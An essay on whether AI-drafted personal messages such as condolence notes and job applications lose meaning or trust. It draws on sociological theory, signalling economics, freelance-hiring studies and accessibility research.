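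Klowait and Erofeeva (2025), in *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT*, take a more relaxed view of concealment. They draw on an earlier Goffman book, from 1959, which compares social life to the theatre. People perform on a front stage, such as a restaurant's dining room, and prepare on a back stage, such as its kitchen. Klowait and Erofeeva think that AI mostly takes over back-stage routines that the audience never saw, such as editing, summarising and first drafts. People still give the visible performance on which their standing rests. Klowait and Erofeeva call this supplementary automation, in contrast to automation that replaces the whole worker.

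One of the authors experienced this as a young researcher in Moscow, translating colleagues' papers from Russian in the evenings for extra money. In 2016 Google Translate switched to machine learning, and one night it instantly untangled a sentence that had taken the author half an hour. The authors ask whether a translator in this position will tell clients or lower the price, and clearly expect neither. The essay is theoretical and relies on anecdotes like this one and on industry reports. Its authors deliberately used AI heavily in writing it, as an example of what they describe.

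The idea suits a eulogy quite well, because the drafting happens backstage and the mourners see someone stand up and get through it. It suits a letter badly, because a letter has no performance apart from its words. Tom won't see Ruth sign her note, so if a program writes it, the program has taken over the part he sees and left her backstage. Klowait and Erofeeva themselves warn that people may end up in backstage roles if AI takes over the tasks that carry symbolic weight.

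They also answer the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's 1970 complaint that Goffman turned everyone into a calculating hypocrite. They reply that people seldom have full information about each other, so people have to go by appearances, and managing those appearances is part of making oneself understood at all. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built a much larger theory on the same problem of incomplete information.

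### Messages that the reader completes

As Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) explain in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, Luhmann thought that minds are closed to one another. No thought leaves the mind that has it, and communication does not transfer meaning from one head to another. When two people meet, neither can know what the other will do, and each one's choice depends on the other's. Communication arises as a way of coping with this double uncertainty. Over time, their exchanges form a history from which both develop expectations.

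On this view, trust can't depend on seeing into someone's mind. The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, who works in Luhmann's tradition, says that choosing a partner we trust makes deception less likely without ruling it out, and that this has nothing to do with access to the partner's thoughts. Tom knows Ruth through years of her behaviour, including what she said when he was in trouble before and whether the dinners she promised happened. One generated note is a small part of that record, which may be why it seems wrong to call it a catastrophe. But if most of that record came from a program, Tom's expectations of Ruth would rest partly on how the software writes.

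For Luhmann, a message succeeds when its receivers use it to produce thoughts of their own, whereas the usual view is that they must end up with at least some of what the sender had in mind. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito gives her own article as an example, since her readers don't need to think what she thinks, and couldn't. She argues that a language model can therefore take part in communication without understanding any of it, as long as it supplies contributions from which people can make information that matters to them.

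This fits the way condolences can prompt a reader's own memories, which critics tend to overlook. Tom might read a generated line about his father's kindness and remember him showing two nervous teenagers how to reverse a van. The memory and the comfort are Tom's own, and the program needed no information about either. People have drawn similar comfort from card verses by writers who never met the dead.

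But Esposito is mainly describing someone who knows they are consulting a chatbot, whereas Tom doesn't know that Ruth's message was generated. If he completes the message, part of what he supplies is a false picture of Ruth sitting down to think about him. Esposito also concedes, in *Answer engines and other communication partners*, that users still go to human sources when the author and the exact wording are crucial, and she counts personal communication among those cases. Her theory explains how generated words can mean something to Tom, but it doesn't justify sending them under Ruth's name.

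The philosopher David Gunkel accepts the loss of the author in *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*. The title comes from a 1967 essay by the French critic Roland Barthes, who traced the idea of the author as the authority over a text to Europe from about the middle of the sixteenth century. Before that, myths and scriptures circulated without such an author. In eighteenth-century England, copyright law made the author an owner, largely because printing had made copies worth money. Barthes thought the meaning of a text lay "not in its origin but in its destination", with the reader. Gunkel concludes that generated text makes obvious what was already true of all writing, and that losing the author frees readers from an authority they never needed. His more scholarly essay, *Does Writing have a Future?*, makes the same case against older assumptions about authorship and meaning.

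Lionel Trilling dated the rise of sincerity to roughly the same period as Barthes's author. If both ideals have a beginning, the demand that a letter come from the person who signs it may not be permanent. But this history isn't enough to extend Gunkel's argument to condolence notes. Readers of *Hamlet* manage very well without being able to ask Shakespeare what he meant. A condolence note is different because Tom can ring Ruth to ask what she meant, and because "I was so sorry to hear about your dad" leaves hardly anything to interpret apart from who sent it.

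Gunkel ends his essay by pointing out that readers can't be certain he wrote it, since a program could generate any assurance he might add. This is a real problem between strangers, but friends have other evidence that they care about each other, such as cooking a meal for one another.

### Paying someone to do the personal part

Arlie Hochschild, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, worried more about the person who hands over a personal task than about how the reader interprets the words. Her 2012 book *The Outsourced Self* describes a market that sold similar help before chatbots could write love letters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Outsourcing your life* (2012), she interviewed more than 100 people about the personal tasks they paid others to do.

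Salon (2012) recounts how Grace Weaver, 49, hired a love coach named Evan Katz, who helped her write her dating profile, took her photograph and offered to read the replies. Publishers Weekly's *The Outsourced Self* notes that Katz also went by e-Cyrano. The book describes wedding planners too, including one who will write the story of a couple's romance for them. Dissent's *Love in the Time of Privatization*, a review of the book, adds that online dating consultants are used to being their clients' "dirty secret". People were therefore already passing off hired words as their own in courtship and keeping quiet about it.

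In Case's *'Ghostwritten Lives'*, Hochschild is quoted describing all this as people "being invited into living ghostwritten lives". She was careful not to condemn her interviewees. She had hired a carer for her own elderly aunt, 3,000 miles away, and the aunt flourished. She was interested that nearly everyone kept something for themselves, and that what they kept varied. A woman with a love coach insisted on sorting through the replies herself. A bride left almost everything to a planner but chose the dress with her mother. Hochschild thought such people were trying to "re-personalize" what the market had made impersonal. Ruth does much the same if she lets a program write her note but insists on the van.

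Hochschild feared that if professionals always do something better, people will lose confidence in themselves and their friends to do it at all. One woman told Hochschild that a friend who couldn't listen skillfully would do better to give her money for a psychotherapist. The early years educator who worries about writing unaided seems to have reached a similar point through software, with only a template and some practice.

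In her Dissent review, Megan Erickson says she thinks Hochschild romanticises the past. Hochschild contrasts her grandmother's plain wedding, with cider and sandwiches, with a planned one for 150 guests in a rented mansion. Erickson attributes the difference to class, since the grandmother lived in the Gilded Age. She also doubts that every intimate task enriches the person who does it, because "some of them are just hard work". Writing dozens of thank-you letters after a wedding can be this kind of task.

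Another part of Hochschild's case doesn't apply to generated text. She followed the people who did the outsourced work, among them a Filipina nanny in America who gave her employers' daughter the love she couldn't give her own children back home. A program that drafts a birthday card doesn't separate a worker from her children, so in this respect generated text is less harmful than the market Hochschild described, even though it reaches many more people.

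Her former doctoral student Allison Pugh has applied the argument to AI. Pugh studies what she calls connective labour, defined in the Stanford Center on Longevity's *FIVE QUESTIONS* as "seeing the other and having the other feel seen". She says AI can perform a person's skill, but nobody can automate the relationship between two people. Her research is on paid work such as teaching and therapy, as Public Books' *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together* describes, but it suggests why the sentence about the van matters more than its style, because only someone who had been there could have thought of including it.

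### If everyone came to expect it

These writers can agree on most of the facts about Ruth's note and still disagree about what has been lost. The disagreement would be clearer if, in ten years, everyone assumed that condolence notes were written with help, as they now assume of public speeches.

For those who follow Goffman, that would repair most of the damage, because the split between author and principal would be as open as it is with a printed card. People might then find other ways to show which words they chose themselves. Van Nuenen and colleagues doubt that a general rule to disclose AI use would be enough at work. They would rather decide which kinds of human involvement must stay visible, and to whom. Among friends, it might be acceptable for a program to help with the wording if the sender has read the message and means it.

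Gunkel would see little to repair, because he thinks we lose only a fiction about where meaning comes from. Esposito's position is somewhere in between. She thinks communication does not require understanding, but she still counts personal messages among those where the author matters.

Hochschild thought the convention itself could be the harm. One of her interviewees, Michael, lived in a San Francisco neighbourhood where parents openly hired planners for their children's birthday parties, so no one was deceived. Michael couldn't see the point of a party planned by a stranger who didn't know the child, so he put on his five-year-old's party himself. It went badly, and a neighbour told him to leave such things to the experts. Someone who sends their own clumsy note when fluent generated ones are the norm might hear something similar. Still, Michael held the party himself, and most of Hochschild's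 interviewees kept some things to do themselves, which suggests that such a convention may spread without replacing everything people do for themselves.

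## The economic view: writing as a costly signal

Tom has only Ruth's word that she is sorry about his father. He believes her, as most people would believe an old friend, but somebody who hardly cared could have written the same sentence. Economists call words that take no money or effort to say "cheap talk". *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains that cheap talk works as long as nobody gains by lying. Once somebody does, listeners discount what they hear, and even honest speakers have trouble convincing anyone. Reputation and the threat of punishment keep many people honest, but strangers often have neither to go on, so they look for evidence in what the other person does.

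### Spence's condition

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used hiring to explain how an action can serve as evidence. Employers want able workers but can't see ability directly. If an employer offers extra pay of G to any applicant who seems able, all applicants will say they are able, because saying so takes no effort.

Now suppose there is also a harder task, such as finishing a degree, which costs an able applicant A and a less able applicant L in time and trouble. The able applicant gains G − A by doing it, so it is worth doing if G is larger than A. The less able applicant would gain G − L, so it isn't worth doing if G is smaller than L. The two behave differently when both conditions hold:

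A < G < L

If a degree brings extra pay worth 6, and earning it costs an able applicant 4 and a less able applicant 10, the able applicant gains 2 and the less able one would lose 4. The employer can therefore trust the degree without checking anything else. The degree is a costly signal, an action that is believable because it costs less for people who have a quality than for people who would have to fake it.

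A costly task distinguishes people only if it costs some of them more than others. If it costs everyone the same, either everyone does it or nobody does. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin discussed this with Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia Business School, using the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe may have no use for dead lions. The test works because brave hunters can pass it and timid ones can't, and it stops working if the tribe gets guns.

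Language models weaken writing as a signal in roughly the way guns weaken lion hunting, but how much depends on whose costs fall. If the less able applicant's cost falls to 4, both applicants do the task and the employer learns nothing. If the program halves both costs, to 2 and 5, the costs still differ, but both are below the extra pay of 6, so both applicants do it. The task would separate them only if the extra pay were between 2 and 5. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue more generally that a less costly signal can retain some power, but only where less is at stake.

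In a second version of the signaling model, the cost is the same for everyone but the gains differ. If a task costs C, and one person would gain more than C from doing it while another would gain less, only the first person does it. An observer then learns how much somebody wants something, rather than how good they are at the task.

### The letter that became too easy to write

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which a program makes persuasive letters easier to write but leaves the writer worse off.

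A professor writes to an employer about a student, who is equally likely to be strong or typical. Only the professor knows which. A lukewarm letter costs the professor nothing and a glowing one costs 4. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one, since professors like all their students to find work. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one.

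The professor can't praise every student, because the employer would then learn nothing from the letters and would lose money on average by hiring. The employer can't act on every glowing letter, because the professor would then write one for every typical student, since each would cost 4 and bring a gain of 6. They reach a balance when the professor writes glowing letters for all the strong students and half the typical ones. Two out of three glowing letters are then for strong students, so an employer who hires based on one gains 1 two-thirds of the time and loses 2 one-third of the time. This averages to zero, so the employer is willing to hire on some letters and ignore others.

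The employer must hire just often enough to make the professor indifferent between praising a typical student and not. If P is the chance that the employer hires a student with a glowing letter, then 6 × P = 4, so P is 2/3.

Then the professor gets a language model, and a glowing letter costs 1. The professor still writes one for half the typical students, because that share depends only on the employer's gains and losses, which haven't changed. But the equation for how often the employer heeds a glowing letter is now 6 × P = 1, so the employer heeds only one in six.

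| Average per student | Glowing letter costs 4 | Glowing letter costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the employer heeds a glowing letter | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| A strong student's chance of the job | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| A typical student's chance of the job | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| What the professor spends on writing | 3 | 3/4 |
| What the professor gains from hires | 4 1/3 | 1 1/12 |
| What the professor is left with | 1 1/3 | 1/3 |

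The professor saves 2 1/4 on writing but loses 3 1/4 from fewer hires. Strong students lose the most, although they did nothing to cause this and the professor described them accurately. Glowing letters are as reliable as before, since two in three still describe a strong student. The employer acts on fewer of them because the professor would write one for every student if the employer still trusted them as often.

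By the same algebra, as long as a glowing letter costs no more than 6, the professor ends up with exactly a third of its cost, so every further cut hurts the professor and a free letter would be worthless. The professor would do better to promise never to use the program but, as Immorlica and colleagues point out, has no way to make that promise binding. The game and its numbers are invented, so the example shows that lowering the cost of writing can hurt the writer, but not how often it does.

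### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied real job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire remote workers for small jobs. Workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications to them.

To measure how well a proposal fitted its job, the researchers had a language model read both and score the proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker understood the goal of this particular job, and four were about general quality, such as clear English. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another from the same worker. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a human reader's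 no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Effort was measured as the time between a worker first opening the job post and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. A signal can evidently take little effort and still be useful, if enough people don't make that effort.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers cared about tailoring. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26 (most prices in the study were between $30 and $250). Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and this held among proposals by the same worker. They were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could therefore treat a well-tailored proposal as a sign of effort, which predicted good work.

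In April 2023 the platform gave paying members a button that wrote the proposal for them. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the 18-point scale, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024 the step up in tailoring was worth about $15, down from $26, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer were less tailored, perhaps because workers were editing the program's text. Workers who had spent longer on an application still did better work, but employers could no longer see that effort in the proposal.

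All these results come from what workers and employers actually did. Galdin and Silbert write of a collapse, which describes the link between tailoring and good work better than it describes employers' behaviour, since $15 is still some way above zero. Other things also changed over the period. For example, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of easier writing.

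To isolate the effect of losing this signal, they built a mathematical model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would have happened if letters had carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able workers also tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to compare. These results are simulated rather than observed, and they assume that letters carry no information at all, whereas real employers still gave them some weight in 2024.

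Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's writing tool with a simpler measure of tailoring, based on the words a letter shares with the job post. They used more than five million letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs, covering eight months of 2023. After the launch, employers relied less on letters and more on workers' reputation scores, which sum up past jobs and reviews on the site. The link between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation scores and callbacks grew stronger by 22%.

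Employers gave reputation more weight than before only when choosing whom to contact, not when making the final offer. The researchers found no change in overall hiring or wages. This is slightly at odds with the simulated 5% fall in wages, but workers used the tool for only about 17% of the letters they sent after its launch, and the data end five months after the launch, which is a short time for a market to adjust.

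Applicants who wrote their own letters lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, though some of those may have come from ChatGPT. Employers couldn't tell which letters were which, although the larger fall suggests that they sometimes guessed. The hiring data therefore give some support to Srivastava's worry that readers would grow suspicious of genuine texts. Suspicion grew more among employers who had recently hired through the site. They cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while newcomers cut it by just over a quarter.

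Most workers submitted the program's letter with little or no change, but the same worker was more likely to get an offer on applications where they had spent longer editing. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise in the offer rate of about two-thirds of the average for such letters. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them better, so the editing may not have caused the offers.

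*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model by other researchers in which AI makes applications less informative. Employers in the model therefore rely more on experience and may turn away newcomers who would have done the job well.

### When AI makes skill easier to see

In these studies, AI helped weaker writers resemble stronger ones. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), the study behind the podcast conversation, shows that AI can also widen the gap between them. In its model, an employer sees a pitch whose quality depends on the sender's expertise and effort, the boost from AI, and luck. The employer makes more mistakes if AI helps novices more, because pitches become more alike, and fewer if AI helps experts much more, because the gap widens.

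They illustrate this with an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos and has no art training. She and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. Both improved with the generator, but the artist improved more, because the artist knew which techniques and historical styles to ask for.

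The researchers recruited 343 people through a website that pays participants in online studies. Some had worked in data science or management consulting and wrote pitches for jobs. Others had been entrepreneurs in retail or education and wrote pitches for investors. Each wrote pitches in their own field and in one they didn't know, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience read the pitches and estimated how likely it was that each writer had real experience in the field.

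Readers' estimates about the writers were 4 to 9% further from the truth when the writers could use ChatGPT. Readers also became more willing to pay for a background check or a market study. But they judged writers from countries where English isn't the main language more accurately when those writers could use ChatGPT. The researchers' explanation is that people with long careers, in education for instance, learn the English terms for their own industry even if their general English is shaky, so they can guide the program well, whereas novices with shaky English can't.

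The average effect is modest, and the pitches were not for real jobs. Readers also knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, unlike Tom and most employers. The experiment dates from 2023, and a newer model might write a convincing pitch for a novice whose English is poor, so the advantage for experts may have shrunk or disappeared.

Even so, the principle is useful for thinking about personal writing, because language models help some senders more than others. If a program made all prose equally smooth, a memory like the van might stand out more clearly, since a mere acquaintance has no such memory to include.

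### What the seller charges

These studies took the program's price as given. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) examines what happens when a company sets the price to make a profit. The paper is purely theoretical, and its argument is easiest to follow with numbers that fit its assumptions.

Suppose each unit of polish in a letter costs an able writer 4 by hand and a less able writer 10. With the program, checking the text costs the able writer 1 per unit and the less able writer 2, and the company charges both a membership fee of 4 plus 1 per unit. A letter with one unit of polish would cost the able writer 6 with the program and 4 by hand, so she writes by hand. It would cost the less able writer 7 with the program and 10 by hand, so he subscribes. Once he has paid the fee, each extra unit of polish costs him 3, while it costs her 4. This reverses Spence's condition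 for small improvements, so readers can't tell from a slightly better letter which of them wrote it.

In the model, competition between companies that sell the same program drives the membership fee to zero and the usage price down to the cost of running the program. If that cost is 1 per unit, polish costs the able writer 2 per unit and the less able writer 3. The able writer regains her advantage, and readers can again tell from letters who is able.

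But the able applicant may have to write far more. Suppose an applicant gains 30 by appearing able. When everyone wrote by hand, three units of polish were enough to deter an imitator, because they would cost him 30, and they cost her 12. With the program, she needs ten units to deter him, so her total cost rises to 20 even though each unit costs her less. Vaccari concludes that AI assistance can leave people worse off overall even when employers still learn exactly who is able.

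The model also includes evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Able people have a bigger advantage there, so a long enough trial can separate the two groups by itself. But a longer trial doesn't always help the employer, because the company selling the AI can change its offer in response. In some cases it stops selling to able writers and starts selling to imitators, and the employer ends up knowing less.

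### From ability to care

Tom may want to know how much Ruth cares, which has little to do with how well she writes. He isn't hiring her, and he won't think less of her if her note is clumsy. The first version of Spence's condition, in which some people find a task easier than others do, therefore doesn't fit friendship well. The second version, in which the task is equally hard for everyone but some people gain more from doing it, fits much better. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use both versions in their account of personal relationships.

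Suppose spending an hour on a letter is a burden of 5 to anyone. Ruth expects to know Tom for the rest of her life, and comforting him and keeping his friendship is worth 10 to her. A former colleague only wants to seem kind, which is worth 2 to him. Ruth writes and the colleague doesn't, so Tom can treat an hour's letter as a sign of care. If a program reduces the burden to 1, both of them write, and Tom can't tell from the letters which of them cares. The professor's example works the same way, since a glowing letter takes the same effort for either student but the professor gains more from placing the strong one.

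Wojtowicz and DeDeo call an action that gives evidence about someone's mind a "mental proof", and their main example is the apology. The offence gives the injured friend a reason to doubt the offender. A good apology answers that doubt with two kinds of evidence. Working out what went wrong takes effort, which suggests that the offender values the friendship, and describing it correctly shows that the offender understands it. They think both are necessary, because a heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that sounds offhand. A language model can produce the appearance of both. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a similar account of crisis hotlines, where callers take comfort from knowing that somebody listened, and lose that comfort if they suspect that a volunteer pasted their message into a program.

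This argument is theoretical, and the large datasets behind the economic view come from hiring. Experiments on how recipients respond to perceived effort better test whether people reason this way about friends. There are also reasons to expect the theory to fit friendship only in part.

Old friends seldom need proof that they care about each other. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say costly signals matter most where people can't establish trust in another way, as at the beginning of a romance or when two people rarely meet. Tom has known Ruth since she learned to drive, so the theory predicts that a generated note would do little harm between them. It predicts much more harm between people who met last month, or between friends who have fallen out.

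Critics and economists also value the effort of writing for different reasons. For Spence, the effort is worthwhile only because it reveals something, and he recognised that signalling could be wasteful. If Tom had another way to know that Ruth cared, an economist would be glad for her to save the hour, but critics would still regret the loss of her attention.

The cost of writing also varies between people for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Suppose a dyslexic friend of Tom's values comforting him at 10, but writing a condolence letter costs the friend 12. The friend stays silent, while the fluent colleague, for whom a letter costs only 1, sends a charming one. Tom could easily misjudge both. If a program cut the friend's cost to 3, the friend would write, and Tom would no longer be misled by the silence. But what Tom can learn from a letter depends on how far the cost falls, since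 a moderate fall enables people who care but struggle with words to write, while a fall to almost nothing enables everybody to.

Modest writing help seems to have a similar effect in hiring. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and the learning of elite skills, reports a field experiment by other researchers in which jobseekers given writing assistance that didn't generate text were hired more often and at higher wages. There was no sign that employers were less satisfied. The help seems to have made applicants easier to understand without making them all alike.

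Even a printed card, which takes a little money and a minute to choose, distinguishes people who noticed that Tom's father had died from those who didn't. A message generated from a one-line request to a chatbot does too, since Ruth had to know about the death to type the request. The automatic reply does not, because Tom would get the same message whether or not she had noticed.

### Other ways of showing care

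When cover letters became less informative, employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories. Friends might likewise come to rely on things that a language model doesn't make easier, though this is an inference from the theory and from employers' behaviour. Spence's condition suggests judging each possible substitute by how hard it would be for somebody who didn't care to provide it.

Handwriting does rather badly on this test. Copying out a generated note takes perhaps five minutes, so a handwritten card proves that the sender spent that time on it, but little about who composed the words. That effort may still be enough to make the card a useful signal. The freelancers spent about a minute and a half on each proposal on average, and employers learned something from the proposals because many applicants had sent the same text to everyone.

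A phone call is harder to fake. The caller has to spend as long on it as the person at the other end, and can't easily prepare for what Tom might say. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow from computer science the idea that it is much easier to convince someone you know something when they can ask you questions, because a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance. Tom can ask, "Do you remember what he shouted at the roundabout?", and Ruth's answer will show whether she does. He can't question a recorded voice message, and she could be reading out a script.

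Being there in person is the strongest signal by this reasoning. Wojtowicz and DeDeo stress that each person has one brain and a fixed supply of attention, which no technology has enlarged. If Ruth brings Tom dinner on Thursday, she gives up that evening however good the software is. But presence has the same flaw as letter writing, because how hard it is depends on more than how much someone cares. Spending an evening with Tom is much harder for a friend who lives abroad or has a baby at home, and such friends used to show what they felt by writing letters.

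Shared memories work differently, since Ruth can mention them with almost no effort. The van is good evidence of who the sender is but weaker evidence that she stopped to think about Tom, particularly if her assistant can search years of her messages and photographs. The assistant could put the van into the automatic reply, and Tom would be touched by a memory that Ruth hadn't recalled.

The closest equivalent to a work history is an existing friendship, and somebody who joined Tom's office last month doesn't have one there yet. A thoughtful letter used to be one way for a newcomer to start a friendship. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a similar example, in which a student without connections could once interest a busy professor with a well-written email. If people stop trusting such messages, it will mainly hurt those who don't yet know anyone.

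People could instead try to protect the old signal by agreeing not to use AI for certain messages. *When the Scaffold Stays On* mentions a similar case at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. After the site banned AI-generated text, answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part. Similarly, if friends insisted on condolence letters written without AI, the letters might be better evidence of care, but some people who would have liked to write might not.

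## The view that help with words brings people closer

After Stack Overflow banned generated text, its answers improved but fewer people wrote them. Defenders of assisted writing worry most about the people who stop writing.

Many people who send a generated note were never going to write the heartfelt letter that critics tend to compare it with. Someone who finds writing slow and humiliating, as a dyslexic person might, or who learned the recipient's language at thirty, or who can't think straight after a death, may otherwise send two stiff lines or nothing. The recipient could misread that as indifference.

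Even people who are uneasy about generated messages accept some uses of them. Olivia Tai and Scott Claessens told the Associated Press, in an article that ABC News republished, that AI could be reasonable for couples who don't share a native language and for people with dyslexia. Claessens's concession carries some weight because his own research suggests that people see AI users as lazier and less trustworthy. Alice MacLachlan, a philosopher at York University in Toronto who studies the ethics of apology, points out that we expect an apology to be both heartfelt and well made. Some people are much better at the second part than others. Zahn (2023) reports in *ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity* that MacLachlan likes the idea that "language has power and that power might be shared more equitably".

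### When the alternative is silence

Tori McCun's father died suddenly in June 2023, and she told Zahn that grief and stress had sapped her resolve to write a eulogy. She turned to ChatGPT despite her three sisters' misgivings. She had it ask her questions about her father, answered them with memories she collected from her siblings, and adjusted the draft it produced. She says the mourners responded warmly, but her sisters are still uneasy about her use of ChatGPT.

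McCun's family supplied everything the eulogy contained, and the program's questions may have drawn out memories that wouldn't have come up if they had started from a blank page. This defence applies less well to Melissa Buckley, who used ChatGPT to prepare a video message for her stepson's wedding. She was moving offices and had no energy to think about what to say, so without the program she would probably have prepared the message on a later evening rather than not at all. But she gave the program details about her stepson and then made the points in her own words.

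People with dyslexia have wanted this kind of help for some time. *LaMPost* (2022) describes an early email-writing tool for dyslexic adults, built on a language model. The people who tried it were keen on its rewriting features, but the model's mistakes made it unreliable, according to *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026). Current models make far fewer such mistakes. One engineer interviewed for *An Empirical Investigation of the Experiences of Dyslexic Software Engineers* (2025) now runs whatever they are trying to write through ChatGPT. None of this shows that dyslexic people's friends hear from them more often, which the argument about silence depends on.

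Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025 by people who described themselves as autistic. Some typed in a jumble of thoughts because they couldn't start a task otherwise. Others used ChatGPT to soften their own blunt drafts and to work out what ambiguous messages meant. One wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had brought only a vague reply about "later", and ChatGPT turned this into a calm request that the colleague take the lead.

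Another user began the same way and got good results, but ended up unable to send an email without asking ChatGPT what to say. The user described this as "computer algorithms interacting with people through me" and said it felt like "the ultimate masking". Masking is the tiring work of suppressing autistic traits to fit in. People choose what to post, so the posts can't be used to estimate how many users had this experience. This user had presumably once written emails unaided. A program that at first helps someone who would otherwise say nothing may later replace messages the person could have written, and after a while neither the sender nor the recipient can easily tell which is happening.

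### Help that carries the sender's own words

A translator or an editor works from what the sender has already said. Ruth's rewritten draft still mentions the van, but the note generated from her one-line request can't. The argument about access is strongest for translation and editing, because a person who struggles with words usually has something to say.

Qin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication*, tested such a tool in spoken conversation. They paired 25 native Chinese speakers with 25 native English speakers on video calls. The Chinese speaker described in English where figures lay on a screen, and the partner tried to arrange a matching set. Each pair did one task with the tool and one without. When stuck, the Chinese speaker could say or type the thought in Chinese and receive an English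 version. Meanwhile, the partner saw the notice "Please be patient, I am using a translation tool now" and could send back an emoji or a short message.

With the tool, the Chinese speakers rated their confidence in speaking at 5.64 out of 7, against 4.54 without it, and found the task less demanding. Their worry about disrupting the conversation fell from 5.00 to 4.33, but that difference could be chance. Among the six who thought their English was below average, it fell from 5.89 to 4.89, which is unlikely to be chance, though six people is a very small group. Eighteen of the English speakers thought the tool helped. The tool worked as its defenders would hope, because it helped the weakest speakers most and left them to decide what to say. But the participants were strangers sorting shapes, so the study did not test how the tool affects friendships.

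An earlier tool, also by Qin, took people's half-formed ideas and suggested what to say. It didn't reduce anxiety or workload, and some users felt worse. The researchers attributed the failure to awkward pauses, so it may not mean that only translation helps. The tool had no notice to explain the pauses to the person waiting.

In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), non-native speakers used different kinds of help to write with new English slang, such as the phrase in the title. An AI rewrite made them more confident, but native speakers did not reliably judge the results to be more competent. A dictionary gave writers the most confidence, and native speakers' ratings supported that confidence. Confidence still matters to those who think help with words brings people closer, because a nervous writer has to feel able to send a message before a friend can receive it.

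*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues. People discussing politics could accept a language model's more polite rewordings of their messages, which also acknowledged what the other person had said. Their partners had a better opinion of the conversation, and the rewording didn't systematically shift anyone's views.

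A rewrite can also alter what a person is saying. Yang and colleagues asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about something stressful, then showed them a version that a language model had reworded more constructively. "I failed" might become "I am learning". Most felt better after reading the new version, but they also felt that it was less their own and less true to how they were. Nobody sent these texts to anyone, but a friend who received one would read about a person who was coping, and might not call.

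Some people take advice from AI and then choose the words themselves. Participants in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of people who ask AI how to handle a conversation, said that the advice calmed them, made them less angry and improved their empathy, though some worried about losing their uniqueness. These are self-reports, and an angry person who feels more empathetic may not seem so to the other person. But most of the critics' complaints don't apply to this use of AI, since the sender still writes the message and thinks about the recipient first.

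### Suggested replies between strangers

Unlike with a translation, the program writes the answer in a suggested reply and the sender only picks it. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how such replies affect live conversation. They paired 438 online workers and had each pair discuss a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes. The app offered Google's suggested replies to some participants, chosen at random and independently of their partners. Participants could not see whether their partner had suggestions or which of the partner's messages came from them.

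Suggested replies made up 14.3% of the messages, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages a minute. Afterwards, everyone rated how cooperative, warm and likeable they had found their partner. Because suggestions were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate how using them affected a partner's opinion. The more someone used them, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer their partner felt to them. These estimates are rough, and the true effect on cooperation ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

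The researchers then told participants what suggested replies were and asked how often they thought their partner had used them. The guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The more people suspected their partner of using suggested replies, the less cooperative and likeable and the more domineering they found the partner, regardless of how often the partner had actually used them. But suspicion was not randomly assigned, and people who found a partner cold may have concluded that a machine was writing. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that suggested replies improved relations and only weak evidence that suspicion harmed them.

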